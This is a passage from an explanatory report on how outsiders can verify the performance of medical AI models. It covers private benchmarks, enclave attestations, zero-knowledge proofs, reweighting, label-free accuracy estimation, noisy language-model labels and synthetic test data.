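A low score at one site can also help auditors understand the model. Ramwala and colleagues repeated their analysis without cancers diagnosed within six months of the mammogram, many of which were probably already present. The AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.68 in Washington and from 0.77 to 0.71 on average in the other seven groups, which closed more than half of the gap. This suggests that much of the difference came from Mirai detecting existing cancers better elsewhere, and that it was only slightly worse in Washington at predicting future ones.

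A low score at a single hospital can have other causes, such as a different scanner, wrong labels or too few patients. The organisers of the tumour competition weighted every institution equally in the ranking so that large ones would not dominate. This makes failures at small hospitals count, but it gives a score based on a handful of patients as much influence as one based on hundreds.

### Language models and private notes

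Keeping test data out of training is especially hard with language models, because developers train them on huge collections of text. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes 35 benchmarks, or standard tests, covering medical work such as writing clinical notes and answering patients' messages. Fourteen are public and seven are open to people who obtain approval. Bedi and colleagues kept the other 14 private to protect patients, comply with regulations and keep the tests out of training data.

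Private records make the tests more realistic. Bedi and colleagues cite a finding that only 5% of evaluations of medical language models use real health records, while many of the rest use exam questions. They created 13 new benchmarks, 12 of them from health records. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) reports that some of the private datasets are available only to the organisations that hold them. A Stanford research centre runs the leaderboard and chooses which models to test, so developers cannot simply submit their own.

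An outsider can download the code and rerun the 14 public benchmarks, or 21 with approval. Reproducing those scores would be a reason to trust the testing procedure, but the overall ranking also includes the 14 private benchmarks, which could contain their own errors. Cost is a smaller obstacle than access. Bedi and colleagues estimated that running all 35 benchmarks would cost at most about $800 to $1,800 per model.

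Free-text answers are especially hard to check from outside. In 13 of the benchmarks, the model writes an answer, such as a visit summary, and three other language models grade it. Bedi and colleagues compared these grades with clinicians' ratings of 56 answers from two benchmarks. Agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the 0.43 between clinicians. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.69, so the automated graders could be much worse than a clinician. If the patient's notes are private, an outsider who doubts a grade cannot check them to see whether the summary left out an allergy.

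### Why should an outsider believe the score?

Whichever arrangement a hospital uses, outsiders receive the score from people who may benefit from it. A developer could send the hospital a better model than the one it sells. A hospital that has already bought the product could drop difficult patients from the test data or change the scoring code. Honest staff can also mix up two versions of a model.

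Registering hashes prevents some of this. A buyer can hash the model it receives and compare the result with the registered hash. But a match does not prove that the hospital ran that model, or that the published score came from that run. Hardware enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can each provide this evidence.

### Sealed hardware

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the computer's owner should be unable to see or change what happens inside. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software the enclave has loaded. The signing key never leaves the chip, and anyone can verify the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

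*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model inside an enclave when the developer and auditor do not trust each other. The enclave starts up and attests to its software. After checking this attestation, the developer encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test data and scoring code. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result, and publishes an attestation linking that result to the hashes of the model, code and data. This keeps the test data hidden from the developer and the model hidden from the auditor. Later, a user can demand an attestation that the model answering their questions is the one that was tested.

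This would let the hospital test a model without being able to copy it, which MedPerf does not ensure. However, Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype in Amazon's cloud, so a hospital using the same setup would have to send its records there. Its contracts may forbid this even if the records are encrypted. An enclave on the hospital's own computers would avoid the transfer.

The prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model processed 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second in the enclave and 202 on a graphics processor. At those speeds, generating 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours in the enclave and 17 minutes on the graphics processor.

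The cost per token was about 48 times as high, mainly because the model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. That multiplied the cost by about 22, and putting the model in an enclave roughly doubled it again. Some newer graphics processors support enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that using them could reduce the overhead to about five times.

The enclave also had too little memory for the original model, so the researchers compressed it by storing each weight less precisely. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, while the original, which could also take in longer text, answered 58.9%. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original. But the score applies only to the compressed model, so a hospital that uses the original would need a separate test.

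An attestation is also only as reliable as the hardware. Users have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers would make a false score harder to produce. But it would also increase the risk to privacy, since a flaw in any one machine could expose the records.

### Mathematical proof of a score

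A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation gave a particular result. It reveals nothing else about the calculation's secret inputs, and it does not depend on a sealed chip. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

The software first rewrites the model as a list of arithmetic conditions that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. The developer then runs the model on the test records as usual, and for each record the software generates a proof that a model with a particular hash turns this input into this output. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the outputs with the labels and calculate the score without seeing the model's weights. An additional proof can show that the score was calculated correctly, so that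 the individual outputs stay secret too. If a user later doubts a prediction, the developer can prove that it came from the same model.

Checking a proof took less than three seconds for every model in the study, but producing one could take much longer:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one prediction | Time for 1,000, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 48 minutes |
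| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 52 minutes |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 10 hours |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 32 days |

The time needed to generate a proof depends on how many operations the model performs, which is why nanoGPT takes longer than an image generator with four times as many parameters. A language model predicts one token at a time, so a long answer needs hundreds of proofs. Several computers can share the work, but each needs a lot of memory. The file used to generate nanoGPT's proofs took up 219 gigabytes.

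Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the enclave, has 32,000 times as many parameters as this version of nanoGPT. But the times in the table are from 2024, and South and colleagues used a general toolkit that accepts almost any model, so specialised or newer methods may be faster. Proofs were already practical for a simple risk score based on a regression formula, taking only 0.1 seconds per prediction. The decision-tree models that hospitals use may be much larger than the small one in the table.

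Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the model and the records from the person checking the result, but whoever produces the proof needs both. Such proofs therefore cannot replace federated evaluation, though the two could be combined. In a MedPerf test, the hospital already has the model and the patients' records on its own computers, so it could attach a proof to the score without revealing either to anyone else.

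South and colleagues acknowledge that a score on a completely unknown dataset is uninformative by itself. They suggest publishing the dataset's hash along with separate proofs of facts about it. For example, a hospital might prove that its test set includes at least 500 readmissions and that a third of the patients are over 65, without revealing any records.

### When the calculation is right but the test is wrong

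An attestation or proof can establish that a particular model, test set and scoring program produced a particular score, but not that the test patients resemble those the model will be used on or that their labels are correct. South and colleagues say that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the tumour competition had used enclaves, the hardware would have produced valid attestations for scores based on the 125 faulty outlines.

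A hospital could also cheat before the calculation begins. It could remove the hardest patients before hashing the dataset, or it could prepare ten test sets, run the model on all of them and publish only the best result, with a valid proof.

Most of the remedies involve people rather than cryptography. The committee can set rules in advance for choosing patients, and the hospital can publish a hash of its test set before it receives the model. An auditor working inside the hospital can compare the number of patients in the test set with the number of admissions, then check a sample of labels against the original records. Requiring the hospital to log every run would make it harder to hide bad results.

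Checking labels takes experts' time, so it helps to know which cases to check first. Zenk and colleagues found that the 20% of cases where the previous winning model disagreed most with the expert contained 54.4% of the major labelling errors. But an auditor who corrects only these cases will tend to raise the model's score, because cases where the model and the expert made the same mistake will still count as correct. To avoid this, the auditor should also have doctors relabel a random sample without seeing the model's predictions.

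## Can performance be estimated without patient records or without labels?

Federated evaluation needs a hospital that has staff to run the model and labels to score it against. Some hospitals will share only summary statistics, such as the percentage of patients who are over 65 or have diabetes. Others have patient records but do not yet know the outcomes. An evaluator can still estimate the model's performance in both cases, but only by making assumptions that can't be tested without the missing data.

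### Reweighting patients to match another hospital

A developer with only averages from another hospital can make its own patients resemble that hospital's by giving some of them more weight than others. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) turned this idea into a general method.

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones. Half of the developer's 1,000 test patients are in the older group, so the model's accuracy on the test set is 0.80. Another hospital reports that 80% of its patients are in the older group. To estimate the model's accuracy there, the developer gives the 500 older test patients 80% of the total weight and the 500 younger ones 20%, so each older patient counts four times as much as each younger one. The estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.74.

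A real table may list dozens of averages, and the weights have to match all of them at once. Let wᵢ be the weight of patient i, zᵢ the list of that patient's characteristics, and μ the list of averages from the other hospital. The method chooses the weights that

maximise −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

subject to Σ wᵢzᵢ = μ, Σ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

Many sets of weights meet the three conditions and make the weighted patients match the table. In the example, the developer could put the older group's entire 80% on a single patient, but the estimate would then depend heavily on whether the model was right about that person. The expression to be maximised, called entropy, is largest when all the weights are equal, so the method picks the matching weights closest to equal. These weights are proportional to e^(ν·zᵢ), where ν has one number for each average in the table, so the computer has to find only a few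 dozen numbers, even for a million patients.

The developer can then recalculate any score that allows weights. Accuracy and the Brier score become weighted averages. For AUROC, each pair of patients counts in proportion to the product of their two weights.

Averages are more informative if the hospital reports them separately for patients with and without the outcome, as the first table of a medical paper often does. The weights can then reproduce, for example, both the readmission rate and the percentage of readmitted patients who have diabetes.

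Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. A common approximation for the effective number of patients is 1/Σwᵢ². In the example this gives 735, so the 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 735 equally weighted ones.

The method needs labelled records, but they don't have to come from the developer. El-Hay and Yanover used British primary care records to evaluate stroke risk scores that other teams had published. An outside auditor could similarly reweight MIMIC patients to match a table from a private hospital, if MIMIC includes the inputs the model needs.

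### How close the estimates come

El-Hay and Yanover first tried the method on simulated hospitals, where they knew the models' true performance. The models had an AUROC of about 0.85 on the developer's patients and 0.73 on outside patients, so using the internal score as the estimate would have overstated performance on outside patients by more than 0.1. With 5,000 patients in each dataset, the reweighted estimate was off by an average of 0.011 to 0.043.

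The error depended on how much the correlations between patients' characteristics differed between the hospitals, because the table of averages did not include those correlations. For example, two hospitals may both report that 30% of readmitted patients have diabetes and 30% have kidney disease, even if these are mostly the same patients in one hospital and mostly different patients in the other.

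The results on real patients were more mixed. El-Hay and Yanover estimated the performance of three stroke risk scores in women with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, using published tables from databases they could not access. For one score, ATRIA, the 95% confidence interval of the estimate included the true AUROC in three of six databases. In two others, the interval missed the true AUROC, but the estimate was still closer to it than the AUROC measured on British patients. The British data defined the outcome differently. Primary care records may miss fatal strokes, so El-Hay and Yanover counted every death as a stroke, and reweighting cannot correct for this difference in definition. They had to leave out two other risk scores and two databases because the published tables lacked the necessary figures.

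*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, by El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, reports a larger test on five American databases of insurance claims and health records, covering about 8.2 million people who were taking medication for depression. They trained models on each database to predict five outcomes in the following year, including seizures, fractures and insomnia, then compared the estimated performance on each of the other databases with the true performance. For most models that used age, sex and 84 items of medical history, the estimated AUROC was closer to the truth than the internal AUROC was. Summary statistics for age and sex alone show little about how two groups of patients differ, and the method did less well for models that used only those two variables. In some of these cases, the estimate was further from the truth than the internal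 AUROC.

The Brier score estimates, which the researchers call "excellent", are less impressive than they sound because only 0.4% to 1% of patients had a seizure, depending on the database. A model that predicted the average risk for everyone would have a Brier score between about 0.004 and 0.010, so even a poor estimate could be off by only a few thousandths. Much of the score also depends on the outcome rate, which a table split by outcome usually gives.

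### When reweighting fails

Sometimes no set of weights can match the table. For example, if some patients at the other hospital have had a transplant and none of the developer's have, no weighting of the developer's patients can match the other hospital's transplant rate. El-Hay and Yanover therefore look for weights that come as close to the table as possible, with a small penalty for uneven weights. The estimate is then for a group of patients that only approximately resembles the other hospital's.

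Even when a match exists, it may depend on very few people. In the American test, people aged 65 and over made up 0.7% of one database and 97.2% of another. To match the second database, each older person in the first would have to count about 5,000 times as much as each younger one. El-Hay and colleagues check for such problems before they calculate the weights, and afterwards confirm that the weighted averages are close to those in the table. If the checks fail, the software gives no estimate.

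These checks work better when the table is detailed. In some cases, the software gave no estimate for the model with 84 items of medical history but gave a poor one for the age and sex model on the same two databases. The patients probably differed in ways that age and sex did not reveal. A table with only a few averages is easier to match, so matching it is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

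The estimate can also be wrong if the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome changes. Suppose the other hospital recently opened a clinic that prevents many readmissions among older patients, and the model is now right for only 60% of them. Its true accuracy there is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.66. A table that lists only ages stays the same, so the estimate is still 0.74.

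Averages split by outcome would show part of this change, because the readmitted patients would now be younger. In El-Hay and Yanover's simulation, one characteristic had only a fifth of its usual effect on the outcome at the outside hospital, but the error was only 0.011 when the correlations stayed the same. However, a new clinic might help only older patients who live alone. If the table doesn't record who lives alone, the weights cannot fully account for the difference.

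El-Hay and colleagues expect a model to need a real external validation eventually. They recommend their method for comparing candidate models and discarding poor ones early. It suits this use because a hospital can publish one table that any number of developers can use without asking for anything more.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A hospital that has just installed a model has predictions for its patients but no outcomes yet. If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital can use them to estimate how often the model is right.

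Suppose the model gives four patients the following chances of readmission, and the hospital predicts readmission for any patient above 0.5.

| Patient | Chance of readmission | Prediction | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0.90 | Returns | 0.90 |
| Gus | 0.70 | Returns | 0.70 |
| Hal | 0.40 | Stays home | 0.60 |
| Ivy | 0.20 | Stays home | 0.80 |

The chances in the last column add up to 3, so the hospital should expect three of the four predictions to be right, an accuracy of 75%. It can estimate sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients whose readmission the model predicted, in the same way. The expected number of readmissions is 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.20, or 2.2. The model predicts readmission for Fay and Gus, whose chances add up to 1.6, so the estimated sensitivity is 1.6/2.2, or 73%.

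Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so accuracy estimates based on their uncorrected probabilities are usually too high. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers and T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75. To estimate accuracy, the developer chooses T so that the average confidence on labelled records equals the accuracy on them. The hospital then applies the same T to its unlabelled records.

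Another method estimates accuracy using a confidence threshold. If a model is right on 80% of the developer's records, the developer finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 80% of those records, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 65% of the new hospital's records, its estimated accuracy there is 65%.

### Calibrating each class separately

A single correction can be right on average but wrong for every class. Suppose a model for skin lesions calls 900 images benign and 100 malignant:

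| Prediction | Number | Average confidence | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 900 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Malignant | 100 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

The overall confidence equals the overall accuracy, so temperature scaling would not change the probabilities. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the model and half of the predictions there are malignant. If predictions of each kind are right as often as before, the true accuracy is 91%, but the average confidence is 83%.

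*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a tool called MOVAL. It fits a separate correction for each predicted class, benign or malignant, so that the average confidence of the predictions in that class matches the share that are correct. It also averages the results of three estimation methods, which the researchers chose separately for each task and measure.

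Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on seven outside collections of skin images and on two sets of everyday photographs that they had blurred or otherwise altered. These were its average errors across the three tasks, in percentage points:

| Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| AUROC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| F1 (a combination of precision and sensitivity) | 20.63 | 14.81 |
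| Sensitivity | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) | 27.32 | 24.10 |

The accuracy estimates are good enough to warn early of a large drop. The sensitivity estimates are much less useful, and sensitivity is often what doctors care about most. An average error of 16 points would make it hard to distinguish a model that finds 90% of cancers from one that finds 75%. This average may overstate the error for a typical medical test, because one set of photographs had 100 classes, some with very few examples. On the set with ten classes, the error in sensitivity was 9.45 points.

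MOVAL did better at estimating how well models outline organs and lesions on scans. Its average error in estimating F1 (the same as the Dice score for outlines) was 3.44 points on two-dimensional images and 7.74 on three-dimensional ones. The tests included scans from other sites or scanners and artificially altered scans.

### What confidence cannot reveal

All these methods assume that a given level of confidence means the same thing at the new hospital as at the old one. Li and colleagues found that this held reasonably well when the main difference was the scanner. They advise users to make sure the patients are similar and doctors define the labels in the same way, although they accept that this is not always possible.

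Better calibration cannot remove this assumption. Two hospitals could have identical records but provide different care after discharge, so that the model is right for 80% of patients at one and 60% at the other. The model would make the same predictions with the same confidence at both. Any method that uses only the records and the predictions would therefore give both hospitals the same estimate, which would be wrong by at least ten percentage points for one of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no estimate from unlabelled data can be guaranteed in general, and they recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe.

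Experience with other models might show how much a given kind of shift usually matters. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a system on many models whose accuracy is known on many datasets, then uses it to estimate the accuracy of a new model. The system is designed for photographs and for models that write database queries. A medical version would need labelled results for many models at many hospitals, which few fields have. The brain tumour competition is one of the few possible sources.

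### Testing predictions with temporary labels

Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, avoid relying on the confidence scores alone. Their method, SUDO, gives the unlabelled records temporary labels and checks which labels make more sense:

1. Run the model on the new hospital's records.
2. Sort the records into groups by predicted probability, for example ten groups.
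3. Take a sample from one group and label every record in it negative. Add an equal number of records from the training data that really are positive.
4. Train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart.
5. Test the classifier on labelled records that the developer held back.

The evaluator then repeats steps 3 to 5 with the labels reversed, calling the group positive and adding real negatives.

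If nearly everyone in the group is negative, the first classifier learns from mostly correct labels and might reach an AUROC of 0.85. The second has to separate negatives from other negatives, so it learns nothing useful and scores about 0.50. The difference, 0.35, is the pseudo-label discrepancy. A large difference suggests the group belongs almost entirely to one class. If the group is an even mixture, both classifiers do about equally well and the difference is close to zero, which means the model's predictions for these patients are unreliable.

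Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford, using two models that had performed well on their original data. Without using the Stanford labels, they found that the discrepancy in each group correlated strongly with the proportion of malignant lesions. In a separate test on product reviews, SUDO also worked on a model they had deliberately made overconfident.

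Another dataset had no labels, so SUDO's results were compared with survival, a related outcome that could be observed. The model used doctors' notes to estimate how well cancer patients could manage daily life. Patients whom SUDO and the model together placed in the healthier group survived for a median of 1.87 years, compared with 0.68 years for the less healthy group. Among patients whose condition was already known, the medians were 2.07 and 0.95 years. Other factors also affect survival, but an auditor could use a similar check wherever the hospital records something closely related to the missing label.

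SUDO evaluates predictions in groups, so a doctor cannot use it to check whether the prediction for a particular patient is reliable. SUDO also needs accurate labels for the developer's held-back records. In a simulation, randomly flipping half of these labels reduced the correlation from 0.99 to 0.33. Changing how the two classes were distributed among the new records could also make SUDO much less useful.

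*Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for estimating Dice scores. The method gives the model's outlines of new images to a second, general-purpose model as examples to copy, then tests the second model on training images that experts have already outlined. Bad examples lead to bad outlines, so the second model's score indicates how good the first model's outlines were. The average error was only 0.025 on the Dice scale, but the new images came from the same six datasets as the training images, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work at another hospital.

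### Why it is easier to rank models than to score one

SUDO can also combine the results for all the groups into a single score between 0 and 1 for the whole model. On the Stanford photographs, the two models scored 0.86 and 0.62, while their real AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.56. SUDO ranked the models correctly, but reading 0.86 as a measure of accuracy would badly overestimate the better model's performance.

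A method can rank models correctly even when its accuracy estimates are too far off to be useful. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and a method overestimates each by 0.10. The ranking is still right because the error is the same for every model. If the errors differ, the ranking can be wrong. For example, if the method overestimates the best model by 0.02 and the second-best by 0.10, the estimates are 0.82 and 0.85, and the hospital chooses the wrong model.

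Ranking two models correctly is weak evidence, since guessing would succeed half the time. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) tested SUDO on six models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The study used labelled images from three American collections in turn to rank the models for PadChest, a collection from outside the United States, and used PadChest's labels only to check the rankings.

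They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's estimated and true rank. A perfect ranking gives a ρ of 1. If two neighbouring models out of six swap places, Σd² is 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. SUDO reached 0.943 with all three collections when the researchers had trained a small classifier on top of each model. Without that training, the correlation ranged from 0.714 to 0.943.

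A random ordering of the six models would be at least this accurate less than 1% of the time. But one of the six was a general-purpose model with no special training in medical images, and it came last every time. If we assume anyone would have put it last, a random ordering of the other five would be at least this accurate about 4% of the time. The three results are also not independent, because they involve the same models and target images.

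A hospital could instead use a much simpler method and rank the models by their AUROC on the labelled source images. With the trained classifiers, this gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, beating SUDO once, tying once and losing once. Without the trained classifiers, it beat SUDO on two of the three collections, at least with the standard ten groups.

Larrea and colleagues argue that SUDO's advantage appears when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled test images from one collection, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the simpler method. However, they reduced only the number of labelled test images. Both the classifiers and SUDO could still use the full training set, which in the largest collection contained about 30,000 labelled images. A hospital with only 100 labels in total might do much worse. The researchers also adjusted the target images to match the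 source's proportion of pneumonia cases, which requires labels that a real user would not have. They say the method doesn't require this step.

Even an imperfect ranking could reduce the number of products a hospital has to test properly before choosing one. But the best model may still be too poor to use. The Stanford model that SUDO ranked first had an AUROC of only 0.67.

### Labels written by a language model

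Sometimes the only label is in a doctor's written report. A language model can read thousands of radiology reports and record whether each mentions pneumonia, and the evaluator can then score an image model against these labels. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, an early model for this purpose, agreed with experts on 95% to 98% of cancer findings. Even at that accuracy, a few mistakes can badly distort a measurement of sensitivity when the disease is rare.

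Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and an image model identifies all of them without any false alarms. The language model also labels all 1,000 as ill, but its specificity is 90%, so it wrongly labels 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill too. An evaluator who relies on the language model's labels counts 1,900 patients as ill, of whom the image model found 1,000, and concludes that the image model's sensitivity is 53% when it is actually 100%.

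Chavoshi and colleagues obtained the same result in a simulation. Their abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but their results section gives 90%, which is consistent with the arithmetic. A specificity of 95% would make the apparent sensitivity 69%.

The effect is much larger for rarer diseases. The same calculation gives the apparent sensitivity of a perfect image model when the language model misses no real cases:

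| Patients with the disease | Label specificity 99% | Label specificity 95% | Label specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes, but even a specificity of 99% is too low for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred. When a disease is very common, the language model's errors instead distort the image model's measured specificity. If 90% of patients are ill and the language model misses a tenth of them, a perfect image model appears to have a specificity of 53%.

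Labelling errors can also hide an image model's faults. Chavoshi and colleagues considered an image model with a true sensitivity of 80%, language-model labels with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and a disease that affected 30% of patients. The image model's apparent sensitivity could be anywhere between 61.8% and 81.6%, depending on how often the two models made mistakes on the same patients. The upper figure is slightly above the true 80% because a shared mistake counts as a correct answer. The models could share mistakes if a radiologist relied on the image model when writing the report, because the language model would then copy the image model's error into the label.

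The language model also has to read the reports, so a hospital that cannot send its records outside would need to run it on its own computers or under an agreement that covers the text.

### Correcting machine labels with a small hand-checked sample

An evaluator can correct these errors without labelling every record by hand. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, combines cheap machine labels for all the records with expert labels for a few of them. To estimate accuracy, the evaluator gives each prediction a machine score of 1 if it agrees with the machine label and 0 if it doesn't. For a random sample, doctors supply the correct labels, which give each prediction a hand score in the same way. The estimate is

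accuracy = (average machine score on the N machine-labelled records) + (average of hand score − machine score on the n hand-checked records)

The first part is precise because there are many records, but labelling errors may bias it. The second part measures and removes that bias.

For example, a model agrees with the machine labels on 76% of 10,000 X-rays. Doctors then label another 400 randomly chosen X-rays from the same hospital. On these 400, the model agrees with the machine labels 312 times (78%) and with the doctors 324 times (81%). The machine labels therefore understate the model's accuracy by 3 percentage points, and adding these to the original 76% gives a corrected estimate of 79%.

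The margin of error depends on how often the machine and hand scores differ. The variance of the estimate is approximately

(variance of the machine scores)/N + (variance of the differences)/n

Suppose that among the 400 X-rays, the machine labels wrongly marked the model down 16 times and wrongly gave it credit 4 times. The variance of the differences is then about 0.049, and the three possible estimates compare as follows:

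| Labels used | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels | 76% | ±0.8 points, ignoring labelling errors |
| 400 hand labels | 81% | ±3.8 points |
| Both | 79% | ±2.3 points |

The machine labels alone give the narrowest margin, but if the combined estimate is right, the true accuracy falls outside it. To reach a margin of 2.3 points with hand labels alone, doctors would have to label about 1,100 X-rays instead of 400. The combined estimate needs fewer hand labels only if the machine labels are good. If the two scores had differed on 15% of the X-rays instead of 5%, the combined estimate would have been no more precise than the 400 hand labels alone.

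The evaluator can correct sensitivity by applying the formula twice, once to the share of patients who have the disease and once to the share who have it and were identified by the model. In the earlier example, the machine labels put the first share at 19% and the second at 10%. A hand-checked sample of 1,000 patients would contain about 190 whom the language model had labelled as ill, but only 100 of them would be ill. The correction therefore lowers the first share from 19% to 10% and leaves the second unchanged, which raises sensitivity from 53% (10/19) to 100% (10/10).

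This is harder when the disease is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten who are ill, too few to measure sensitivity well. The evaluator can instead check a larger share of the cases where the image model and the machine label disagree than of those where they agree, then weight each checked case to correct for its chance of selection. As with the tumour outlines, the evaluator still needs to check some cases where the two agree.

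The same correction works for estimates based on confidence. The evaluator replaces the machine score with the model's calibrated probability of being right and averages it over all the unlabelled records. The evaluator then adds the average difference between the model's actual correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and that probability on a few hundred records with known outcomes. This would distinguish the two hospitals with identical records but different care after discharge, which no method could do from unlabelled records alone.

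The hand-checked records must come from the hospital that the estimate is for. If an auditor measures the language model's mistakes on reports from Boston and uses them to correct labels in Toronto, the result will be wrong if radiologists in the two cities write their reports differently.

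## Can synthetic data serve as the test set?

A hospital that cannot publish its patients' records could publish artificial ones instead. Anyone could then download a labeled test set and rerun the test without the hospital's help. But the score would reflect the model's performance on real patients only to the extent that the artificial records resemble the real ones, and outsiders cannot check the resemblance because they cannot see the real records.

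### Three uses of synthetic data

Researchers use synthetic data in three ways, and readers can easily mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

| Use | Data that train the final model | Data that test it | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on synthetic, test on real | Synthetic | Real | Quality of the synthetic data |
| Test on synthetic | Real | Synthetic | Quality of the model, if the synthetic data are realistic |
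| Develop on synthetic, run on real | Real | Real | Quality of the model |

The first use checks whether synthetic records contain the patterns that a model needs to learn. Fields, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction*, tried it on a public dataset about which students stay enrolled. Models trained on the original records were right for 86% of students. Models trained on synthetic copies were right for only 71%, which is worse than the roughly 78% from predicting that every student would leave. The result is weak evidence about any model a university might use, because the "original" records were themselves an imitation of real education data and the loss of accuracy on real students could be different.

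An outside auditor needs the second use. Developers of synthetic data run the same calculation to check the records rather than the model. They take a model that already works on real patients and treat a low score as a sign that the records are unrealistic. A low score can therefore mean a bad model or unrealistic records, and the auditor cannot tell which from the score alone.

In the third use, synthetic records only help people write code. Fields and colleagues also had access to the records of 720 students at Concordia University Wisconsin, which privacy law prevented the university from sharing. Researchers at three universities wrote their models using mock records with the right columns and plausible values. Staff at Concordia reviewed the code, ran it on the real students' records and normally returned only overall results. The three teams' F1 scores, averaged over students who stayed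 and students who left, ranged from 0.690 to 0.695. Because these scores were calculated on real records, they don't depend on how realistic the mock records were. An auditor could prepare a federated evaluation in the same way, but the hospital would still have to run it.

### How developers make synthetic records

The simplest method is to write rules. For the mock students, a program drew each value from an allowed range, such as 0 to 4 for a grade average. Rules can also exclude impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, but they reproduce only the patterns that somebody thought to write down.

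A simulator imitates the process that produces the data. For example, it might place a tumour of a chosen size in a model of a lung and calculate what a scanner would record. A fitted generator learns patterns from real records and produces new ones. *SynLLM* (Ilaty, Shirazi and Homayouni, 2025) describes the main types of fitted generator. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces records while another tries to distinguish them from real ones. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder adapted to produce new records, and a diffusion model learns to turn random noise into records. Developers can also give a language model a description of each column, summary statistics or a list of medical rules, and ask it to write patient records.

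These methods produce labels differently. With a simulator, the evaluator knows where the tumour is because the program put it there. A fitted generator usually treats the label as one more column, so it might generate a patient's history and then "readmitted: yes". If it has learned the relationship between history and readmission badly, an accurate model will score lower because its predictions don't match the generated labels.

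Synthetic text has a similar problem. A developer might choose how urgent a patient's message should be, ask a language model to write it, and have a second language model check the result. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, warn that the second model may approve the first one's mistakes if both have the same blind spots. They also found that most studies in this field test only on synthetic text, so the scores may measure little more than how well a model handles one generator's style.

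### Sampling error and generator bias

Suppose a hospital has 200 labelled patients, and a model is right for 80% of them. The standard error, which measures how much chance typically moves the result, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The hospital then fits a generator to these patients and produces 100,000 synthetic ones. If the model is also right for 80% of the synthetic patients, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100,000), or about 0.13 points.

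The second figure looks like a huge improvement, but it covers only part of the error:

synthetic score − true accuracy = (synthetic score − accuracy on unlimited synthetic patients) + (accuracy on unlimited synthetic patients − true accuracy)

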